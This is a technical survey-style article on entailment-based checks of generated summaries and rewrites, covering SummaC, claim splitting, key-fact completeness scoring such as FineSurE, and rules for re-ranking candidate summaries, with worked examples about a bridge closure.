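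The most common problem on the restaurant data was the interpretation of values, which occurred in 40 of the 100 disagreements. Systems often wrote "cheap" where the record had a price range of "less than £20", and "adult only" where it had "family-friendly: no". The dataset's conventions allow both, but the NLI model did not treat either as a match. The result for "adult only" is reasonable in ordinary English, since a restaurant can be unsuitable for families without turning children away. The model also matched some wording that the script missed, such as "for all the family" for "family-friendly", apparently because the script's patterns did not include that phrase.

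### Texts that should mean the same

Whether "less than £20" entails "cheap" depends on what the reader already knows. A definition from logic, which Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, give for paraphrases, makes this dependence explicit. Let B stand for the background knowledge that all speakers share. Two texts T₁ and T₂ are paraphrases if and only if

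**T₁ together with B entails T₂, and T₂ together with B entails T₁.**

Their example is "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa." This entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" if the background knowledge B includes the rule that whatever someone paints is their work. The second sentence does not entail the first, because a work could also be a symphony. The two would be paraphrases only if B also contained the reverse rule. Similarly, "cheap" and "less than £20" are equivalent only for a reader who knows the restaurant data's convention, which a general NLI model has not been trained on.

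People use the word "paraphrase" more loosely than a two-way entailment test allows. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a corpus in which annotators judged paraphrase and entailment separately. Of the pairs they accepted as paraphrases, 64% had entailment in both directions, 28% in one direction, and 8% in neither. A strict two-way filter would therefore reject more than a third of these pairs.

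Machine translation researchers had used the idea well before Dušek and Kasner. A good translation should mean the same as a human reference translation, even if the wording differs. Padó, Galley and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Machine Translation Evaluation with Entailment Features*, checked entailment in both directions to catch both deleted and added material. In one of their examples, the translation "Three aid workers were kidnapped" fails to entail the reference because it omits "by pirates".

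Their system predates neural NLI models. It parsed both sentences, aligned their words and computed about 70 features, such as whether names and negations matched. A regression then predicted human ratings from these features. On translations from Urdu, Chinese and Arabic, its sentence-level Spearman correlations with the ratings were 0.545, 0.580 and 0.599, compared with 0.501, 0.573 and 0.552 for a combination of four standard measures. On the Urdu data, the features for inserted and deleted material had almost no correlation with the ratings by themselves, but removing them from the full set lowered the correlation by eight points.

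Khobragade, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Translation Evaluation Using Bi-directional Entailment*, also scored entailment in both directions, using BERT. They converted each entailment probability P into odds, P/(1 − P), and multiplied the odds for the two directions. A translation with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.10 scores 49 × 0.11, or about 5.4, the same as one with 0.70 in both directions. They noticed that this method gives lower scores to translations that are only slightly more general than the reference, which human judges often accept.

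Averaged over each translation system's output, their scores had a mean correlation of 0.957 with human judgements on data from 2014, compared with 0.871 for BLEU. But choosing among candidates requires judging each text individually, and averaging over a whole system hides most of the noise in individual scores. Chen and Eger scored individual translations by the mean of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. These scores had correlations of only about 0.45 with human judgements, well below the 0.62 of BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. They were much better than BERTScore at rejecting translations with a planted error, scoring a correct paraphrase above a corrupted near-copy of the reference about 86% of the time, compared with 65%.

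Results are better in formality transfer, the task of rewriting informal text in a formal style. The Mutual Implication Score also combines NLI predictions in both directions. Its Spearman correlations with human judgements of whether the rewrite keeps the content range from 0.62 to 0.77, according to *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing* (2023).

### Why a summary should not entail its source

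In all these tasks, the two texts should carry the same information. Dušek and Kasner limit their two-way check to data-to-text tasks in which the text has to express every input fact. The strict check fails for summaries because they don't have to express every fact in the source.

Entailment is transitive, so a summary that entails its source also entails every fact the source states, which means it has omitted nothing. Practically every real summary therefore fails strict two-way entailment, because a text can pass only by cutting repetition or using fewer words for the same content.

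Re-ranking does not avoid the problem, because the reverse score still tends to be higher for longer summaries. For example, an accurate two-sentence summary of a thirty-sentence article about the closure of Mill Lane bridge might have a forward score of 0.97 and a reverse score of 0.02. A second candidate that copies 25 of the sentences and adds an invented cost might have a forward score of 0.30 and a reverse score of 0.15. A re-ranker that uses the lower score picks the second candidate, by 0.15 to 0.02, and so does one that multiplies the scores. Averaging them would pick the accurate summary, but between two faithful candidates it would still tend to favour the one that copies more. Replacing the reverse score with the share of the article's facts that follow from the summary doesn't help, since every copied sentence raises that share.

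Dušek and Kasner name two solutions. One is to keep only the forward check. Jung, West and colleagues (2023) illustrate this change in *Impossible Distillation for Paraphrasing and Summarization*, where they used the same method to build training data for both tasks. They had small language models generate large numbers of sentences, paired the sentences and filtered the pairs with an NLI model. For paraphrases, they required an entailment probability of at least 0.75 in both directions. For summaries of single sentences, they applied the same threshold only in the forward direction and required the summary to be less than 0.8 times as long as the original.

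The length limit prevents copying, but this filter doesn't test whether the summary kept the important part. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis give the sentence "Mother Catherine, 82, the mother superior, will attend the hearing on Friday, he said", which a person had shortened to "Mother Catherine, 82, the mother superior, will attend." The short version follows from the long one, so it would pass. "Mother Catherine is 82" would also pass, even though it omits the news that she will attend the hearing.

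The other solution is to run the reverse check only on facts selected in advance, as with the key-fact lists discussed later. With structured data, the selection can be a list of fields. Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, did this for 4,500 plain-language summaries of synthetic menstrual-health records. They chose nine kinds of information that a summary should include, such as cycle phase, sleep and resting heart rate. For each one present in a record, they wrote a reference sentence and tested whether it followed from the summary. The forward check covered every claim in the summary.

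Three language models wrote the summaries, first with minimal instructions and then with detailed rules about accuracy and definitions of medical terms. With the rules and definitions, the share of selected fields that GPT-4o omitted fell from 21.9% to 13.0%. For Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, it rose from 26.4% to 28.6%. Ayadi and colleagues attribute this rise largely to wording, because Phi-4-mini tended to explain a measurement in prose, while the check tested for a direct statement of its value. They had no human judgements to test this explanation against, so it is unclear how many of the reported omissions were real.

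The forward check had a similar problem with the definitions. It first compared the summaries with only the patient's record, so it counted correct explanations of medical terms as unsupported. Ayadi and colleagues fixed this by also accepting any claim that followed from the definitions the model had received. This made explicit part of the background knowledge B in the logical definition.

### Accepting or rejecting a rewritten claim

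Two-way entailment also makes sense when a program rewrites a sentence and should keep its whole meaning. Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, use it in fact-checking claims from conversations. For example, one speaker asks where Elvis is from, and the other replies "He was born in Tupelo Mississippi, but relocated to Memphis when he was 13." A search engine will do better if the claim contains "Elvis" instead of "he", but inserting the wrong name changes the claim. BiCon-Gate decides for each claim whether to use the rewritten version or keep the original.

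The NLI model compares the rewrite with the conversation plus the original claim, in both directions. Let *e* be the lower of the two entailment probabilities, *c* the higher of the two contradiction probabilities, and *sim* a measure of similarity in meaning between the original claim and the rewrite. The score is

**score = 0.4·e + 0.2·sim + 0.4·(1 − c)**

BiCon-Gate accepts the rewrite if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise keeps the original claim. Park and Zubiaga used separate validation data to choose the thresholds, which are 0.50 when the claim serves only as a search query and 0.70 when the system also has to judge whether the claim is true.

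Because the score is a weighted sum, a rewrite does not have to pass each test separately. With no contradiction and a similarity of 0.5, it reaches 0.50 even if its entailment probability is zero, so the lower threshold does not require entailment. The higher threshold requires some, because the other two terms add up to at most 0.6, but *e* only has to be at least 0.25.

The reverse direction has the same problem here as it does with summaries, since one short claim cannot logically entail a whole conversation. In practice, the NLI model's scores were less strict. The rewrite with "Elvis" scored 0.79, which requires both entailment probabilities to be at least 0.47.

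Park and Zubiaga tested the gate on DialFact, a collection of claims that evidence from Wikipedia supports, refutes or leaves undecided. They measured results by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each of the three labels and then takes the average:

| Version of the claim | Macro-F1, correct evidence supplied | Macro-F1, system finds its own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.09 | 22.60 |
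| Rewritten in every case | 61.85 | 20.73 |
| Rewritten only if the gate accepts | 62.93 | 23.22 |

Rewriting the claims raised the share of the correct evidence found in the top 180 passages from 73.9% to 76.5%, with or without the gate. But rewriting every claim made the final verdicts worse when the system had to rely on the evidence it found, mostly because it recognised fewer false claims. The gate accepted about 47% of the rewrites and recovered most of this loss. The improvement over the original claims is small, and with the gate only 35.5% of the system's verdicts were right, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing among three equally common labels. The results with correct evidence supplied are more informative, and there the gate added about one point over rewriting without it.

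The gate also rejected harmless rewrites. Park and Zubiaga had a larger language model, Qwen2.5-14B, rewrite each claim in a single pass, and the gate accepted fewer than 1% of these rewrites. It rejected one, with a score of 0.54, that only corrected the capitalization in a sentence about a television series. Such mistakes do little harm here, because the original claim is always available.

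## Comparing sentence by sentence: the SummaC models

A restaurant record has only a few short facts, so an NLI model can read them all at once. A news article may have 50 sentences, while most NLI training examples pair one sentence with another. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes the poor performance of entailment on summaries to this mismatch in length. It cites an earlier test in which a standard NLI model detected inconsistent summaries with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. *SummaC* instead splits both texts into sentences and compares them in pairs.

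### The pair matrix

Their main example is an article of four sentences with a summary of three, the last of which has no support in the article. When an NLI model received the whole article and the whole summary, it gave an entailment probability of 0.91. Laban and colleagues then ran the model on each of the twelve sentence pairs, with the article sentence as premise:

| Premise | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
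|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The highest value in each column is the best support that any article sentence gives to that column's summary sentence. The first two summary sentences have strong support and the third has none. The mean of the three maxima is 0.67, and it would rise to 0.985 without the third sentence. The matrix also shows which summary sentence lacks support, which a single score for the whole text can't do.

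Laban and colleagues call this rule SummaC-ZS, for "zero-shot", because it needs no training on summaries. It is the same max-then-mean score that Falke and colleagues used in 2019, so a mismatch in length can't explain why that experiment went badly. The choice of NLI model again made a large difference. On Laban and colleagues' test data, SummaC-ZS had a balanced accuracy of 56.9% with decomposable attention, one of the models from the 2019 experiment, and 72.1% with their best NLI model.

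Length did matter for some models. With an NLI model trained only on MultiNLI, balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% for whole texts to 70.3% for sentence pairs. But the best NLI model was also trained on VitaminC, a collection of Wikipedia claims in which small changes to the evidence change whether it supports the claim, and it scored 72.1% on both whole texts and sentence pairs. It scored slightly higher, 73.1%, when it compared each summary sentence with the whole article. A good enough NLI model apparently doesn't need sentence pairs, though the extra training data may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two models also have different architectures.

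### Mean or minimum

As in the 2019 experiment, the mean can hide an invented sentence, especially in a longer summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one invented sentence scores 0.04, the mean is 0.89, while the minimum is 0.04, as in the three-sentence example. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would accept both summaries if it used the mean and reject both if it used the minimum.

Yet the minimum did worse in Laban and colleagues' tests, with a balanced accuracy of 68.8% compared with 72.1% for the mean. This is probably because NLI models make mistakes, and under the minimum one mistakenly low score is enough to fail a faithful summary. Suppose a model wrongly fails 5% of supported sentences, and that these errors are independent. A faithful three-sentence summary would then pass 86% of the time, but a faithful fifteen-sentence summary would pass only 46% of the time. Taking the mean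 reduces the effect of these mistakes, but it also reduces the effect of correct low scores for unsupported sentences just as much.

### Learned weights

Taking the highest value in each column discards the rest, such as the 0.43 from article sentence 3 in the first column. A second model, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and counts the scores in each. With five bins, the first column becomes 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the third becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. A small convolutional layer multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the results to score the summary sentence. The summary's score is again the mean of its sentence scores.

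The actual model has 50 bins, so it has few weights to learn. Laban and colleagues trained these weights on 10,000 summaries, some with errors that a program had inserted, such as an added negation.

The SummaC paper tested its models on six combined sets of human judgements of news summaries, including those of Falke and colleagues and of Maynez and colleagues. The share of consistent summaries ranged from 6.6% to 90.6% across the sets, so the paper used balanced accuracy as its measure. SummaC-Conv averaged 74.4%, five points more than the best earlier method, which generated questions and compared the answers. This was the best result on these data in 2021, and it showed that entailment could compete with other approaches after all.

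SummaC-Conv, which uses learned weights, did worse than the zero-shot version on other texts. *Metric Ensembles for Hallucination Detection* (Forbes, Katlana and Ortiz, 2023) reports a correlation with human ratings of about 0.67 for the zero-shot version and 0.50 for SummaC-Conv on 238 biographies written by GPT-3. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) reports an average ROC AUC of 63.8% for the zero-shot version and 60.5% for SummaC-Conv across seven kinds of summary. One possible cause is source length, since a longer article puts more sentences in the lowest bin however good the summary is.

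### Why the rows are not a reverse check

Each row of the matrix belongs to one article sentence, and each cell in the row tests whether that sentence entails a summary sentence. A row of low scores therefore doesn't show that the summary omits a fact, because a reverse check would have to test whether the summary sentence entails the article sentence.

The Mill Lane article contains the sentence "Inspectors had found cracks in two of its supports." A summary might read "The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two supports." The article sentence doesn't mention the closure, so it doesn't entail the summary, and the cell for this pair gets a low score even though the summary includes the cracks. If the summary reads only "Inspectors found damage", the cell gets a high score, even though the reader no longer learns what the damage was.

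A reverse check therefore needs a second matrix, with the summary sentences as premises and another run of the model for every pair. The first matrix is already slow to compute. On one graphics processor, SummaC handled about 430 articles a minute, compared with 6,200 for a model that read each article and summary in one go. With 100 candidate summaries per article, as in Falke and colleagues' final test, SummaC's rate would fall to about four articles a minute, and half that with both directions.

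### What sentence pairs miss

Comparing sentence pairs works only if each summary sentence draws on a single source sentence. Zhang and colleagues used word overlap to estimate how often this fails. In the four collections they report, 18% to 48% of summary sentences combined material from two or more source sentences. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences did not fit within a window of five sentences, so comparing the summary sentence with pairs or short runs of neighbouring source sentences would often not help.

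In one of their examples, a summary sentence about Lufthansa reports a new legal challenge to a pilots' strike and adds that the strike could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The article mentions the legal challenge in its first sentence and the pilots' strike in its second, but it never gives the figure of 1,000 flights. The summary sentence scored very low against every article sentence. The verdict was correct, but the score would probably have been low even if the article had contained the figure.

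Pronouns can cause the opposite error. Suppose an article reports that Mill Lane bridge has closed and that Station Road bridge has reopened, and then continues "It had been shut for six weeks." A summary that mentions only Mill Lane and then repeats this sentence wrongly implies that Mill Lane bridge had been shut for six weeks. The sentence matches the article word for word, so it passes. Zhang and colleagues found that all the methods they examined gave fairly high scores to summaries with such errors, although their data contained few of them.

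Phrases that report what someone said also cause difficulty. In *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5*, Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett (2022) used GPT-3.5 to summarise hotel and product reviews. It tended to write "The reviewers said..." and to put contrasting opinions into one sentence. A guest who writes that the rooms were clean does not say what reviewers in general said, and the researchers found that such wording interfered with the entailment model.

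Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each summary sentence as separate plain judgements, such as "The rooms were clean", before scoring these with SummaC-ZS. The scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with human ratings of whether the reviews contained the summary's statements, compared with 0.05 for ROUGE. This correlation is still weak, and the rewriting hides one of GPT-3.5's typical errors, attributing a single guest's opinion to "a few reviewers", because it removes those words. They tried to recover the lost information by counting how many review sentences supported each judgement. The share of judgements with at least three supporting sentences correlated at 0.29 with ratings of how well a summary reflected the prevailing opinions.

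### Giving the model more of the source

Zhang and colleagues' own method, InFusE, varies the amount of source text. For each summary sentence, it ranks the article sentences by entailment score and gives the NLI model the best one, then the best two, and so on. It stops when adding another sentence no longer lowers the probability of "neutral", and keeps the entailment score from the step before.

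The ranking adds the entailment scores in both directions. If a short article sentence supports only part of a long summary sentence, it doesn't entail the summary sentence but may follow from it. The reverse direction here only helps find evidence and does not test for omissions.

InFusE had an average ROC AUC of 65.8% on the seven kinds of summary, compared with 62.6% for a method that always uses five source sentences and 58.7% for one that uses the whole document. Its gain over SummaC-ZS was only two points, and InFusE sometimes stops before it has enough evidence.

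*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to split the summary into claims and sort them into those that the source states directly and those that need reasoning. Two small checkers handle the direct claims. For the harder claims, GPT-4o lists supporting facts, writes out the reasoning from them to the claim, and verifies each step. The summary passes only if every claim does.

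This method averaged 74.6% balanced accuracy across five datasets. Treating every claim as direct lowered the average to 67.2%, and treating every claim as one that needs reasoning lowered it to 72.6%. The listed facts may include arithmetic and elementary knowledge from outside the source, so the standard is somewhat looser than strict support by the source.

### Splitting the summary into claims

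Shorter hypotheses should also help, since each needs less evidence. When Zhang and colleagues split the Lufthansa sentence in two, the best score for the part about the legal challenge was about 13 times the best score for the whole sentence.

However, splitting does not reliably improve the verdicts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it raised the ROC AUC from 54.1% to 59.3% on summaries of chemistry papers but lowered it from 76.2% to 73.3% on CNN/DailyMail, where the sentences are simpler. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested eight checkers on ten datasets and found that splitting changed their average balanced accuracy by between -3.3 and +1.2 points and multiplied the cost by two to four.

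Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, looked for the reason. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators labelled each sub-claim and marked the evidence for it in news articles. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each complete rumour was true or false, with different kinds of help:

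| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim, all the evidence | 56.4 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 62.7 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 54.9 |

Akhter and colleagues emphasise the third row and conclude that splitting helps when each sub-claim comes with its own evidence. The last row shows that this is not enough, since without the correct verdicts the result was worse than with no splitting. A real checker has to predict the verdicts. When Qwen did so, the score was 59.6 with separate evidence but only 43.4 with repeated evidence. These results are for rumours, but a summary checker also has to find the right passage for each claim and judge the claim correctly.

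The size of the pieces also matters. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that standard splitting does not produce claims of the size that checkers handle best. Splitting too little can cause errors too. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes multi-part statements that the system left whole and then accepted on evidence for only some of the parts.

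### When splitting changes the meaning

Splitting can also distort a claim. "The bridge will reopen in May if the repairs pass inspection" might become "The bridge will reopen in May" and "The repairs will pass inspection." The source supports neither, so a faithful sentence would fail the check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covers that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

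Splitting errors may have little effect in practice. *VetScore* (2026), a study of long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual check of 120 splits, of which eleven had problems: five slightly changed the meaning, three left a claim only partly split, two contained an unresolved reference such as a pronoun, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected passages by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120. However, this is only one system in one field, and a filter that rejects a summary for a single failed claim would be more sensitive to such errors than an average score is.

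Replacing pronouns with names can also introduce errors. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) criticises a method that makes a language model resolve every ambiguous reference from its own knowledge, because the model may pick the wrong person. The benefit is uncertain too. In the MiniCheck tests, GPT-4 rewrote between 11% and 57% of the claims in seven datasets so that each could stand alone, and no checker became more accurate on average.

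Some newer systems try to keep more of the context. Oomen and colleagues ask for pieces about the size of a clause instead of the smallest possible facts. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes using the pieces only to find evidence and then scoring that evidence against the full claim. In the bridge example, the evidence would then still have to support the condition about the inspection.

### Training on longer and harder examples

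Other researchers changed the training data so that the checker itself could handle longer texts. AlignScore (2023) was trained on 4.7 million examples from several language tasks, including NLI. It still cuts a long source into chunks, but each chunk contains many sentences, so several of them can together support a claim. It takes the highest chunk score for each summary sentence and averages these scores, as SummaC-ZS does with single source sentences. In the MiniCheck tests, its balanced accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 67.9% for SummaC-ZS.

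MiniCheck uses far fewer examples, but each one requires the model to combine evidence. One way of making them starts from a claim:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when taken together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out, and checks that the fact no longer follows. This document does not support the claim.

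The two documents are nearly the same, so a model can't tell them apart by counting shared words. A second procedure starts from real documents, removes one sentence at a time and relabels each claim. Together the two procedures produced only 14,000 examples. Further training on these raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 72.7%. The researchers' best model, with 770 million parameters, reached 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3% at less than 1/400 of the cost.

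Such results may not carry over to other documents. In *Auto-GDA*, Leemann, Petridis and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on answers from systems that search a collection of documents before responding. Small checkers had a ROC AUC of about 0.72, compared with 0.88 for large language models. They narrowed the gap by generating training data for each collection. A language model writes supported and unsupported claims about the documents, a stronger checker estimates whether the labels are right, and the method selects the most useful examples. Small checkers trained on these examples matched large language models with about a tenth of the computation.

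### Questions and answers as units

Even a short claim can mix supported and unsupported information. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an article about a man who died during a measles epidemic. Tests had confirmed that he had measles, but an examination could not establish whether it killed him. A summary of the article states that he died of measles. This claim is unsupported, but that label does not show that only the cause of death is in doubt.

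QASemConsistency divides the text into single links between an event and one of its participants or circumstances. A trained parser finds verbs and event nouns such as "examination", then writes a question and answer for each link. A checker tests each pair against the source. For example, the source supports "Who died? A man" but not "How did someone die? From measles". In the example, the source supports 7 of 12 pairs, but only 1 of 5 claims when the text is split into ordinary claims.

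The smaller units made the task easier for people. Crowdworkers judging the pairs reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 to 0.79, compared with 0.35 in an earlier study where annotators highlighted unsupported words. For 37 pairs of news summaries, Cattan and colleagues also asked people which summary was more consistent with its source, and by how much. They compared these preferences with the difference between the two summaries' shares of supported questions. The Spearman correlation was 0.73 when people judged the questions and 0.54 when GPT-4o did. With highlighted words, the correlation was only 0.11. This test resembles a re-ranker's task, although 37 pairs is a small sample.

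The method still misses some errors. It would treat "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train" as equivalent, because none of its questions covers which event caused the other. It also keeps adjectives attached to their nouns, so if a summary calls John's red car blue, the question about what was damaged fails even though the damaged car was his.

The share of supported questions is an average, so it has the same weakness as the mean in SummaC. If a summary has three serious errors, a score of seven out of twelve understates how bad it is. A filter could instead reject any summary with an unsupported answer, but smaller units give the checker more chances to make a mistake. GPT-4o, the best checker in the study, had a balanced accuracy of 76% to 82% on single questions. Even if a checker accepted 90% of supported answers and its errors were independent,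 a faithful summary with twelve questions would pass this filter only 28% of the time.

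## Checking for omissions against a list of key facts

The forward check can't find omissions, however finely it splits the summary, and a strict reverse check fails almost every summary. The usual solution is to list the key facts that a good summary should contain and test whether the summary entails each one. Reiter (2026), in *Dont ignore omissions!*, traces the idea to the Pyramid technique of 2004, in which people compared summaries with such a list. Language models can now make this comparison, and they often write the list too.

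Counting shared words is not enough for this comparison. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of a question about directors who influenced European cinema. The reference answer includes Jean-Luc Godard, but the generated answer mentions him only as an inspiration for someone else. A word-matching measure wrongly counts him as covered. It also misses Federico Fellini, because the generated answer uses his nickname, "Il Maestro".

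### How FineSurE scores a summary

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, define a key fact as a concise sentence that conveys one piece of key information and names at most two or three entities. Their evaluator gives a language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, two tasks. In the first, the model reads the source and labels each summary sentence either "no error" or with a type of error. In the second, it decides whether each key fact follows from the summary, and from which sentences. This second task is an entailment test, although a general language model does it instead of a dedicated NLI model. The results give two scores:

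**faithfulness = supported summary sentences / all summary sentences**

**completeness = key facts that follow from the summary / all key facts**

In the paper's example, only one of the summary's three sentences is free of errors, for a faithfulness of 33%, but the summary covers three of the four key facts, for a completeness of 75%. Two of the sentences match key facts, so at least one of those two contains an error. A sentence can therefore raise completeness while misinforming the reader, so completeness is not safe to use without the forward check.

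By default, people write the key facts, since they know what matters in their field. If no such list exists, GPT-4 extracts one. Song and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements on two sets of summaries, one for each score. These are the Spearman correlations for individual summaries:

| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.332 | 0.461 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.814 | not tested |
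| G-Eval, which has GPT-4 rate the whole summary | 0.834 | 0.295 |
| FineSurE, key facts from people | 0.839 | 0.677 |
| FineSurE, key facts from GPT-4 | 0.839 | 0.546 |

FineSurE judged single sentences with a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, but its faithfulness scores for whole summaries were barely better than SummaC-Conv's. Its large improvement was in completeness, which G-Eval does not score separately.

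The 0.677 correlation measures only the matching, because the human completeness scores came from the same list of key facts that FineSurE received. When GPT-4 also had to write the list, the correlation fell to 0.546, not far above the 0.461 from counting shared words. FineSurE's matching agreed with the human labels about as well as the three human annotators agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.65 compared with 0.66.

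### Key facts for six kinds of text

What counts as a key fact depends on the kind of text. A summary of a booking conversation needs the price and the time, while a summary of a medical paper needs the findings. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, built a benchmark, MSumBench, with separate criteria for news, medical papers, government reports, bookings, meetings and interviews. It has 25 documents of each kind, in English and in Chinese translation. The key facts come from a three-step process:

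1. The researchers looked for recurring kinds of information in human-written summaries and defined about five to seven categories for each kind of text. For news, these include the main topic, the immediate impact and official statements.
2. GPT-4o extracted candidate key facts from each document and discarded any that did not fit a category.
3. Three language models voted on whether each remaining fact was useful for a summary, agreed with the source and belonged to a category. A fact needed a majority to stay.

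Two specialists in language processing compared these lists with lists from an earlier benchmark that used the same criteria for every kind of text. They preferred the new lists 75% of the time, but agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.48).

Three crowdworkers then checked each key fact against each summary. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.79, compared with 0.58 for faithfulness. However, the workers checking key facts also saw a verdict from Llama 3.1, with a short reason. Annotators for the earlier benchmark had seen a single model's verdict on faithfulness, and Min and colleagues found that 95% of the wrong labels matched it. For faithfulness, they therefore gave their own annotators arguments for and against each summary sentence. They kept the single verdict for key facts, so the 0.79 may overstate how well people agree without help.

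Language models also matched key facts better than they judged faithfulness, although not in every case. On English texts, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.74 for completeness and 0.61 for faithfulness, while Qwen 2.5's had correlations of 0.65 and 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than other models did, and Llama 3.1 rated its own less favourably, so a developer choosing among candidates from one model would do better to have a different model check them.

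The six large language models in the benchmark had English faithfulness scores between 83.5% and 89.4%, but completeness scores between 37.1% and 54.8%. Low completeness scores don't necessarily mean that the summaries were bad, because every summary gets a low score if the list contains more facts than a summary has room for. A fixed completeness threshold would therefore penalize summaries of sources with long lists, but long lists would not affect re-ranking.

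### Combining the two scores

With two scores for each candidate, a re-ranker needs a rule for combining them, and the rule can decide which candidate wins. In this invented example, the source is a longer article about Mill Lane bridge, with five key facts:

1. The council closed the bridge on Monday.
2. Inspectors had found cracks in two of its supports.
3. Repairs will take six weeks.
4. Buses will use the ring road.
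5. The footpath under the bridge will stay open.

| Candidate | Text | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday. Inspectors had found cracks in two of its supports. | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Full | The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports. Repairs will take six weeks and cost £2 million. Buses will use the ring road. The footpath under the bridge will stay open. | 3/4 = 0.75 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
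| Middling | The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday. Inspectors had found cracks in two of its supports. Repairs will take six weeks. Buses will use the ring road. Local shops expect to lose trade. | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The full candidate invents the cost, and the middling one invents the shops' expectations. With F for faithfulness and C for completeness, the harmonic mean is 2FC/(F + C). The four rules give these results:

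| Rule | Short | Full | Middling | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward score (F) alone | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Short |
| Harmonic mean | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.80 | Full |
| Minimum of F and C | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Middling |
| F of at least 0.90, then highest C | 0.40 | rejected | rejected | Short |

The forward score alone suits a teaser printed above the full article. Readers can find the missing facts a few lines down, but an invented fact would mislead them. The harmonic mean weights the two kinds of error equally and lets a high score in one direction make up for a lower score in the other. That is reasonable for a draft that an editor will check against the source, since the editor can quickly delete an invented cost.

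Taking the minimum suits cases where a bad failure in either direction makes the summary useless, but the result is hard to defend here. The full and middling candidates each contain one invented detail, and the full one covers more key facts. It loses only because it has fewer sentences, so one unsupported sentence lowers its score more. Splitting its first two sentences would give it five supported sentences out of six, a score of 0.83, and it would win. Counting claims instead of sentences would reduce this problem.

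Setting a minimum forward score and then ranking the candidates that pass by completeness suits summaries that go out without review, where an invention is unacceptable but readers still need the facts. In the example, this rule picks the same winner as the forward score alone because only one candidate passes. When several pass, the two rules can pick different winners. Suppose a fourth candidate covers four key facts without inventing anything, and an NLI model gives it a forward score of 0.97 and the short one 0.98. The forward score alone would pick the short one, though the difference is meaningless, while the threshold rule would pick the fuller one. The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.80 the middling candidate of the original three would win, and at 0.75 the full one would.

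All these rules count every key fact equally. A summary that omits only the bridge closure scores 0.80 for completeness, the same as one that omits only the footpath. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of medical evaluation, argues that completeness can't be a simple proportion. It describes a study in which models covered many administrative and communication items but often omitted safety-critical actions, such as sending a patient to emergency care. It recommends that such an omission cap the whole score, so that covering minor facts can't make up for it.

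### Adding missing facts, then removing unsupported ones

A system can also use the two checks to repair a text instead of choosing among several. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, do this for AI agents that talk to the same user over a long period. Such an agent can't reread every conversation, so it stores short memory entries. Their system, ProMem, builds these in four main steps:

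1. GPT-4o-mini drafts the entries, while a smaller model separately extracts a list of events from the conversation.
2. The system compares each event with the draft by similarity in meaning, and adds any event that has no close match.
3. An NLI model tests each entry against the most relevant turn of the conversation. Entries that the turn entails stay.
4. A language model splits the remaining entries into single facts, and the NLI model tests these. The language model then corrects or discards any fact that fails.

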